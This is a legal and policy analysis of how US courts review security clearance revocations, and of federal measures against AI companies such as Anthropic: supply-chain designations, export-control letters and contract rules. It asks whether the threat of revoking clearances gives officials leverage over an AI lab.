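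Lee claimed that officials had discriminated against him because of his race and national origin, punished him for protected speech, and relied on a pretext. Katsas (2024), writing for the court in *Lee v. Garland*, held that judges could hear none of these claims. He applied the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some matters to Congress and the president, for two main reasons: the Constitution commits clearance decisions to the executive branch, and judges have no workable standard for reviewing them. To decide whether the FBI had an improper motive, a judge would have to consider whether its stated concern about Lee was a good enough reason, which *Egan* forbids.

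Katsas distinguished *Webster* as a case about the CIA director's statutory power to fire people, not the president's constitutional power over secrets. Randolph had considered the same distinction in *Greenberg* and found its significance "far from evident". He had also described *Webster* as a challenge to the denial of a clearance. But since *Greenberg* was about methods, Katsas could treat these remarks as leaving the question open.

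After *Lee*, courts in the D.C. Circuit can still hear some constitutional claims, but only if the harm does not depend on how officials decide an individual's case. Employees in *Greenberg*, for instance, faced intrusive questions whether or not they later kept their clearances. *Lee* applies only where Congress has not restricted the president's discretion. Katsas found that Congress had tried neither to restrict clearance decisions nor to open them to judicial review. The ACLU of D.C. (2026) disputes part of this reasoning in a brief for Zaid, arguing that Congress's laws on clearances show that the president's power over clearances is not absolute.

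Suppose officials revoke the lab engineer's clearance after an individual review, and the engineer sues, believing the real reason was an article criticising the Pentagon. In the D.C. Circuit, *Lee* probably bars the claim even if the engineer is right. But if investigators had broken into the engineer's flat without a warrant to look for drafts of the article, the engineer could challenge the search.

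Other appeals courts do not have to follow *Lee*. The Third Circuit has allowed constitutional claims about the revocation process, according to the 2025 ruling for Zaid. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a man's case over a clearance that had stalled when he was about to get a federal job. According to Sykes (2026), in *Shiba v. Mullin*, investigators had found serious issues, while the applicant blamed retaliation for his earlier complaints of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit" on review. The government can therefore lose the benefit of that limit by failing to raise it in time, whereas judges must usually apply a jurisdictional limit even if nobody mentions it. This distinction would seldom help an employee, because government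 lawyers nearly always cite *Egan*.

Courts have been more willing to enforce an agency's procedure for firing people. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that in July 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring intelligence agencies to allow appeals by officers fired over diversity assignments. The officers were challenging their dismissals rather than the loss of clearances. The government has asked the full court to reconsider.

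### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued orders against several law firms associated with his opponents. Four sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended the clearances of everyone at the firms while officials reviewed whether keeping them was "consistent with the national interest", as quoted in The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*. They also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings, threatened their clients' government contracts and ordered investigations of their diversity practices.

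The orders tied these penalties to the firms' clients and colleagues. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Mueller had retired from the firm before the order, according to WilmerHale's complaint, as described by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025).

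Four district judges ruled for the four firms and blocked the orders. They accepted that courts cannot decide whether a particular lawyer deserves a clearance, but thought they could review a decision to suspend the clearances of everyone at a firm without considering anyone individually. In Perkins Coie's case, the judge noted that the government did not claim national security had motivated the general policy. The orders referred to the "national interest", a broader and vaguer phrase.

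Other firms settled, and nine pledged a combined $940 million in free legal services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. Trump rescinded his order against the firm Paul Weiss about a week after issuing it, once the firm agreed to do tens of millions of dollars' worth of free work. Paul Clement, who represents the four firms on appeal, told the court that Paul Weiss had done nothing in that week to make its lawyers more trustworthy with secrets.

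In March 2026, the government asked to drop its appeals but changed its mind the next day. The appeals court let it continue, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports.

### Mark Zaid's clearance

Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he represented an intelligence employee whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and said he should be sued, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance.

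The director of national intelligence announced the revocation of Zaid's clearance on social media in March. In a March 22 memorandum, the president told every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Zaid lost access even to a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file, and he had to turn away new clients.

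On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid. The government conceded that no agency had assessed Zaid individually before revoking his clearance. Ali reasoned that Zaid was challenging the lack of an assessment rather than the result of one, so *Greenberg* applied and *Lee* did not. He found that Zaid would probably succeed on three claims:

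- **Retaliation.** The First Amendment forbids officials to punish someone for protected speech, which includes representing clients against the government. Ali found that this work was the only reason for the revocation.
- **Due process.** The government had shut Zaid out of his chosen career and damaged his reputation in public, without giving him a chance to respond.
- **Right to counsel.** The revocation kept clients from using the lawyer they had chosen.

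The retaliation claim would be the most useful to an AI lab's employees. The right-to-counsel claim depends on Zaid being a lawyer. The due process claim relied heavily on public accusations of disloyalty, and Ali accepted that a revocation alone does not show harm to someone's reputation. If officials quietly suspended the imaginary lab's head of security and the lab found them other work, that person's due process claim would be much weaker.

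The government appealed on January 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* reports that the government argued in its brief that courts lack standards for judging who can be trusted with secrets, even when someone challenges a decision on constitutional grounds. Ali's injunction restored Zaid's clearance, but his reasoning would still let agencies assess Zaid through their ordinary procedures.

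### The May 2026 argument

On May 14, 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's. Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard are Obama appointees, and Neomi Rao is a Trump appointee. The court had allowed each side 20 minutes in the firms' cases, but the arguments lasted more than two hours, according to *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026).

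Abhishek Kambli argued for the government that courts cannot review the president's reasons for revoking a clearance. Judge Srinivasan asked whether that would cover a decision based on race, and Kambli said yes. Judge Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli agreed that courts could not review that either, according to Law & Crime's *I don't think you want to open that door* (2026). He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government took the same position on what would happen if a president revoked someone's clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe.

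These answers follow from the government's theory, though they sound extreme. If a court may not ask about motive at all, it cannot make an exception for the worst motives. Kambli compared the clearance power to the president's power to pardon. A bribe might still be a crime even if no court could restore the clearance.

Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, emphasised that the president had decided first and then told the agencies to carry it out, without notice, investigation or appeal. Rao asked what would happen if a president revoked the executive orders that set the procedures and then decided an individual case, according to Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation*. Lowell said courts could still review how the president made the decision. Rao replied that the substance of a revocation is for the executive branch to decide. Her question points to a weakness in relying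 on procedures that a president created and can change.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) described the government as having gained little ground, though judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided D.C. Circuit panel sided with the Pentagon in September in a separate procurement dispute with Anthropic, but that case did not concern clearances.

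### Is a blanket suspension different?

The firms' best argument is that *Egan* protects a judgement about a person, and nobody made such a judgement about their lawyers. Clement pointed to a Perkins Coie lawyer who received a clearance on February 12, 2025, after an exhaustive individual review, and soon lost the use of it along with everyone else at the firm. Some of those colleagues were about to serve as military reserve officers. Officials could hardly have applied all 13 adjudicative guidelines to each person in that time. A judge can see this from the dates and text of the orders, without reading a secret file or predicting whether anyone will leak.

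The firms also have a good answer to the objection that courts would end up granting clearances. A judge could set aside the blanket order and leave DCSA free to review any lawyer in the usual way. If a review found that a lawyer had hidden debts to a foreign bank, DCSA could still revoke that lawyer's clearance, even though the firm had won its case.

The government's best argument is that the president's power over clearances comes from the Constitution, while presidents created the procedure for judging people individually. A president may also make sensible decisions about groups, and the ordinary rules already exclude nearly all foreign citizens. Rao gave another example, denying clearances to Hezbollah supporters, and Clement agreed that a president could do that. Rao then asked how a court could uphold that exclusion but strike down one aimed at a president's political opponents. To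 distinguish them, the court would have to decide which beliefs make people untrustworthy, which is close to the judgement that *Egan* leaves to the executive.

The firms seem right that a court can review the absence of any individual procedure, because that is a question about method, which courts can review under *Greenberg*. Their argument that the court should consider motive is weaker, because the court in *Lee* also rejected a retaliation claim. Ali answered that Lee had challenged the substance of a decision, while Zaid challenged the way the government made it. But much of the harm Zaid proved, such as losing clients, came from no longer having a clearance, and he would have suffered it even if the government had revoked his clearance carefully.

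Limiting review to blanket or summary decisions would also have an odd result. A president who suspended 300 people in an afternoon and announced a political reason could lose in court, while an official with the same motive who gave each person a file, a hearing and a plausible reason might win. The individual procedure would still give employees some protection, because trained adjudicators would have to sign the reasons and some might refuse. Employees could also keep working until officials suspended or revoked each person's clearance.

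Frank Kendall's case could test the distinction. The government revoked the former Air Force secretary's clearance on August 7, 2026, claiming he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and said he would sue, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). He has hired Zaid as his lawyer. Unlike the order against Zaid, this revocation came with a specific security reason, so the government can more easily describe it as an individual judgement. If officials followed the usual procedure, *Lee* would be a serious obstacle for Kendall, even with proof that they wanted to punish a critic.

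### SentinelOne

No AI lab is known to have lost its clearances in this way. The closest case involves SentinelOne, an American cybersecurity company. Its chief intelligence and public policy officer in early 2025 was Chris Krebs, who had led the federal government's cybersecurity agency during Trump's first term. Trump fired him in November 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that fraud had decided that year's election.

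On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of his work in government. It also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne. As with the law firms, the clearances were suspended pending a review of whether they were consistent with the "national interest". Trump accused Krebs of misconduct in the memorandum but made no specific allegation against any other SentinelOne employee.

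SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, that it would cooperate with the review, and that it did not expect a material effect on its business. Most of its customers bought commercial software that uncleared staff could build and support. But under the suspension, the cleared employees could lose part of their work because of a colleague's dispute with the president.

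Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, telling colleagues that he needed to fight the matter outside the company and give it his full attention. There is no public evidence that SentinelOne forced him out. His departure did not automatically restore anyone's clearance, because the memorandum made the suspension depend on a review, not on his employment there.

The industry said little at first. Reuters asked 33 large cybersecurity and technology companies and three industry groups for comment, and only one of the groups, the Cyber Threat Alliance, gave one. Later that month, dozens of security experts signed an open letter, organised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asking Trump to withdraw the memorandum. Individuals could speak more freely than companies that sold to federal agencies or held clearances, though some companies may have seen no reason to join another firm's dispute.

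SentinelOne does not appear to have challenged the suspension in court. Its employees could have made much the same argument as the law firms, that the government suspended their clearances as a group because of someone they worked with, before examining any of them. They would have found it harder to show retaliation for their own speech, since the memorandum concerned what Krebs had said. Neither the government nor the company appears to have announced how the review ended, so it is unclear whether or when the employees got their access back.

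## Federal pressure on AI companies that needs no clearance

Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which DCSA had granted after 18 months of vetting, when it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026. Over the next few months, officials shut Anthropic out of military supply chains, told other contractors to stop dealing with it, and later restricted its two best models so tightly that the company switched them off for every customer. The measures they announced did not include revoking the clearance. Any power that clearances give officials is in addition to these measures.

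### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had used a version of Anthropic's model Claude built for national security work since March 2025. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military typed into Claude.

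In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

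Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want a supplier to be able to veto military operations. On February 24, 2026, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a company's products from some or all government procurement on security grounds. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it, and either threat could have frightened it into signing.

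### The February and March designations

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

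The formal finding came on March 3 under two statutes, Sections 3252 and 4713. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Other agencies acted before the paperwork was done. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

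### The California judgment

Anthropic went to court on March 9. It had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. A company has 60 days from the notice to file there (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other case, in the federal district court in San Francisco, covered the challenge to section 3252 and to the two announcements of February 27.

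On March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction that blocked all three. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still change suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin's most important finding was that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. In the government's only written analysis of the risk, a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin pointed out that Anthropic's use limits had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. Nobody had called the company a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

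The technical case against Anthropic also failed. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on military systems. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that any company selling an opaque AI model could do the same.

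The government's behaviour made its fear less believable. On March 4, the day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "we are very close here". By April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the White House was discussing further collaboration.

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before cutting it off. The Constitution requires both when officials take away a company's right to compete for federal contracts while publicly damaging its reputation. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and it did not let him forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

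### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

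The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had written the *Lee* ruling on clearances, wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority gave both verbs a neutral meaning. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on this reading, "manipulate" means to arrange or control something skilfully, and "deny" means to decline to allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

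Under those definitions, Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. The company trains each new version of Claude to behave in certain ways, so it could make a future version refuse to do things the Pentagon wants. Keeping the old version would avoid this, but the majority wrote that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

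The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It called any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, replied to them, and was denied reconsideration on June 3.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Section 4713 lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, which suggested to her that the word implies deception. On that reading, a supplier that states its limits openly and enforces them honestly is not a saboteur. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

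### Why the courts disagreed

The two statutes explain much of the difference:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Reviewing court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
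| Result | Anthropic won in August | The government won in September |

An American company with a published usage policy fits the term "any person" much more easily than "adversary". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

Lin was also judging much broader measures than the D.C. Circuit, which had to consider only whether Claude should stay in the Pentagon's own supply chain. A security reason is more plausible there. A fear that Claude might fail in battle does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a boot manufacturer's accountants should. The breadth of the orders before Lin made punishment a more likely motive.

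But the courts also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence of motive. The D.C. Circuit thought the refusal to sign had caused the exclusion, while Lin thought the refusal alone would not have caused it. She relied partly on the government's argument in a filing that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If officials believed that, signing would not have removed the risk.

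Lin has the better argument about motive. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but Michael's memo cites Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. That is hard to reconcile with a finding that speech played no part. The best argument for the D.C. Circuit is that officials might have reached the same decision without the publicity, since they had been demanding the new terms for months.

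The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also too broad. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under it the Pentagon could designate any of them whenever it disliked a refusal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier should not reserve control over lawful military uses of a technology that the armed forces depend on. This is a good reason not to buy from such a supplier, but a weaker one for a formal finding of risk. Officials do, however, need some way to deal with contractors who build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon.

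Both courts examined Anthropic's retaliation claim. Katsas had held in *Lee* that judges could not hear such a claim about an individual clearance decision, but in Anthropic's case he considered the evidence and found it insufficient. A company with stronger evidence might therefore win.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less chance to respond than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed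 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The government may also contest the California judgment. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that people expected an appeal.

For now, the California judgment lifts the government-wide ban and the order to other contractors. The section 4713 designation, in force since March, still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including products that contractors supply for them. Even a company that eventually wins can therefore lose its military business for most of a year while the courts decide whether officials acted lawfully.

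### The export-control letter of June 12

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June was faster and affected far more people. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. The department can also tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular product now needs a licence. It does not have to write a general rule first or apply the same requirement to competitors.

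The letter of June 12 covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, including foreign citizens living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

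Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, including Americans. It did this to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An online service may know a customer's email address and credit card number but not their citizenship, which makes it hard to block only some users. A hospital in Ohio, for example, would have to check the citizenship of every doctor who uses the model. Anthropic could build a system for these checks, but probably not in one evening, and every mistake in the meantime might break the law.

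Officials therefore shut down a product for the whole country with a letter that, on its face, restricted only foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the letter. As a result, the customers who lost access and other outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of it.

The Commerce Department began to relax the restriction after about two weeks. Mayer Brown reported that by June 30 the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. Executive Order 14409 also uses the phrase "trusted partners", and the White House began messaging labs about them on June 25, so the two processes may have been connected. Officials now approved the customers Anthropic served, whom it had previously chosen itself.

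A similar letter would have much the same effect on the imaginary lab as a clearance requirement, but sooner. The 28 foreign citizens who work with its weights would lose access at once, as would foreign employees among the other 1,900 staff who use the model to write software. A clearance requirement would take months to put into effect and would not affect the lab's customers.

The lab would also have trouble challenging the letter in court. Such letters usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts set aside unreasonable agency actions. The lab could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. But it might well prefer to negotiate, since it would be losing customers every day the letter was in force, and the department that sent it would also decide on the lab's licences.

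### Section 3(b) of the June memorandum

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 offers security help to willing companies. Section 3(b) also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless officials grant a waiver.

One of those policies bars materially changing a military AI system without federal approval. Suppose the imaginary lab sells the military a model and twice replaces it with a safer version without asking. An agency could treat this as a pattern and end the contract, even if both replacements worked well. A single disagreement during negotiations would be a much weaker reason to end it, because the section is about repeated conduct.

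This is the mildest of the three measures, because a company that sells nothing to the agencies has no contract to lose. Agencies can already end a supplier's contract for convenience, so section 3(b) adds an instruction to do so. An official who wants to keep a useful supplier now has to explain why the company's conduct does not count, or get a waiver.

The waiver lets the government keep a contract that its own rule would otherwise end. If the lab's model runs a system that nobody can replace before next year, ending the contract would hurt the military more than the lab. But a waiver also lets officials treat two companies differently for the same conduct. The lab might keep its contract because its model is hard to replace, while a smaller supplier loses one. A company that needs a waiver also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it.

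### How the measures compare with revoking clearances

The measures differ most in how much they hurt the government. When the Pentagon excludes a supplier, it has to replace that supplier's products and may end up with worse ones. An export-control letter can cut off American hospitals and banks, which will complain to Congress. Revoking the clearances of a lab that does classified work for an agency will delay that work. But if the lab holds clearances only to receive security briefings, officials who revoke them lose little beyond the lab's cooperation and perhaps the safety of its model weights.

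| | Supply-chain designation | Export-control letter | Section 3(b) | Clearance revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Two procurement statutes | Export-control law | A presidential memorandum, carried out through contract terms | The president's constitutional power and executive orders |
| **Speed** | Formal finding within days; up to 180 days to remove products | Immediate | On written notice, after repeated conduct | Suspension within a day; individual revocation usually takes months |
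| **Who is hit** | The company, and contractors who use its products in government work | Foreign users and staff; in practice, every customer | Companies that sell to national security agencies | Cleared staff, and the company if its work depends on them |
| **Court review** | Yes, including retaliation claims, but the courts have split | Narrow, mainly constitutional claims and limits on the department's powers | Mostly claims for money | Very limited for individual decisions in the D.C. Circuit; disputed for blanket ones |
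| **Cost to the government** | Replacing the product | Lost access for American users, and lost export sales | Losing a supplier, unless officials grant a waiver | Delays to its own classified projects; little if the lab only receives help |

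## Whether clearance revocation gives government leverage over an AI lab

Federal officials can hurt an AI company through procurement rules or export controls without revoking any clearances. Clearances are a separate concern because even a lab that sells nothing to the government may need them to accept security help, and officials could later threaten to revoke them.

### The argument

The argument that this threat gives officials leverage has five premises:

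1. Effective security help depends on classified information.
2. Only cleared people may receive that information.
3. Officials can withdraw clearances with little review.
4. The lab cannot soon replace what it loses.
5. Officials would accept the cost to themselves.

If all five are true, officials can supposedly get concessions from the lab that are unrelated to security. Suppose the imaginary lab has sued an agency, and an official hints that the lab's clearances would be safer if it dropped the case. How much would the lab give up?

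Let *C* be the cost to the lab of dropping the lawsuit, and *L* its loss if it no longer has clearances. Let *p* be the chance that officials withdraw the clearances if the lab refuses, and *q* the chance that they withdraw them anyway after it gives in. If its managers care only about cost, they should give in only when

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

If *L* is $40 million, *p* is 30% and *q* is 5%, the lab would pay up to $10 million to avoid the threat. It would drop a lawsuit worth $8 million to it, but not one worth $50 million.

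Premises 1, 2 and 4 affect the size of the loss, while premises 3 and 5 affect the chance that officials carry out the threat. Even if all the premises are true, the leverage could be small because the lab might not lose much. The premises also leave out *q*, and the lab has no reason to give in if doing so does not make the clearances safer. An official who succeeds once may make another demand, so the lab should include later demands in *C*.

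The closest real example of a concession is from the law firm Paul Weiss, which promised free legal work that Singh's *National Security or Nothing to See?* values at $40 million. President Trump then withdrew his order against the firm. But the order threatened much more than the firm's clearances, so nobody can tell how much the clearance threat contributed to the concession. SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company whose clearances Trump suspended, expected no material effect on its business.

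### Published positions on clearances and control

No published work appears to make the whole argument, with revocation as the threat, but several make parts of it.

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that the US government will gain control of AI labs through many partial measures, without taking ownership. The thirteen groups of measures it lists include mandatory clearances for key researchers and the power to classify some of a lab's research. In one scenario, set in 2029, the government responds to Chinese progress on autonomous weapons by requiring clearances and putting its own representatives on labs' boards.

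The essay treats clearances as a way to check staff, monitor them and limit what they pass on. It does not discuss threatening to revoke clearances. A reader commenting below the essay comes closer to that subject, asking whether officials could control a lab's decisions by "mostly informal, unannounced" means. Privately hinting that clearances might be revoked would be one such means.

Some authors want the government to take over much of the labs' security. In addition to clearances, Arnold's plan would treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies, in which the American national security community would run the physical, cyber and personnel security of the partnership's computing clusters. The proposal acknowledges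 that this would probably have a severe effect on recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in an interview quoted in *Control Plane* that intelligence agencies would at the very least have to run security for the labs.

These plans are meant to stop spies and prevent catastrophes, which are good reasons for strict security. They would also make most people central to a lab's work depend on federal approval.

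Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that officials already get their way without clear legal authority by asking to be involved in a lab's decisions. Labs agree because they fear something worse, Leicht says, and they "never call the bluff". Leicht also expects secrecy to reinforce itself, because once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make policy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently joined OpenAI, is also worried about secrecy. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026), he fears that classified testing under the intelligence agencies could end with the government deciding who gets access to the best models.

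Leicht's account supports the idea that labs give in to vague threats, but it also suggests that clearances matter less. If labs already comply with requests that have no legal force, officials hardly need to mention clearances. Officials also have faster tools, such as export controls. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes June's export-control order against Anthropic as a direct expression of the control the United States can exert over any AI lab.

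Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, and that company executives as well as officials could demand exclusive access to it on security grounds. Officials with leverage over a lab might restrain such an executive. But the same leverage would help an official planning a coup, and outsiders can rarely see why the government withdrew a clearance. A power that courts and Congress can examine would be a better safeguard.

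### Premise 1: effective help depends on secrets

Much useful help does not depend on classified information. People whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. One complained that agencies share too many technical details that companies can find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. The RAND researchers also cite a 2019 survey of security practitioners, in which only 15% to 18% named a government sharing programme as their main source of threat information. Agencies also publish some of their best practical advice, such as a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to use.

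The survey is weak evidence about AI labs, however, because few companies attract the best efforts of a foreign intelligence service. The most valuable information an agency could give a lab might be that a particular service is targeting it, but the agency may be unable to share that without revealing a source.

Unlike commercial red teams, some Pentagon teams can also use classified reports to imitate the methods of foreign hackers. Government tests can also run longer. A team from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, spent eight months attacking a single federal agency's network, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. But the testers are the ones who need the secrets, and the lab mainly needs a list of what to repair. Premise 1 therefore seems right about learning who is attacking and how the government knows, but often wrong about learning what to fix.

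**Safeguard: unclassified versions.** The RAND researchers describe how a tearline, the declassified extract of a secret report, could work in practice:

1. Intelligence agencies write a tearline about a campaign of fraudulent emails aimed at AI labs.
2. A single federal agency sends it to the labs' security teams.
3. Each lab searches its systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
4. The agency removes the labs' names, shares the results with the intelligence agencies, and gives more details to any lab that found signs of the attack.

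Everyone at the hypothetical lab could read the tearline, including the foreign engineer who designed part of the system that guards the weights. If officials later stopped helping, the lab could still use every warning it had received.

Tearlines arrive later than secret briefings, and a cautious official may remove the detail that makes a warning useful. The larger problem is that officials can stop sending tearlines as easily as they can stop giving secret briefings, and no employee gets a hearing when they do.

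An industry-wide programme would make it harder for the government to drop one company quietly. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them federal threat intelligence and rapid help after an incident. An official who wanted to punish the imaginary lab would then have to remove it from a programme that still served its competitors.

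### Premise 2: only cleared people may receive the secrets

This premise is nearly true as a matter of law, but revocation may affect very few people. If the lab vets its own staff and keeps classified information out of its main systems, a dozen people can read the classified reports while everyone else works without a clearance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that labs build "clearance-like systems" outside federal classified programmes. The lab's managers would then decide who could access the model weights, and an official could not end anyone's access by withdrawing a clearance.

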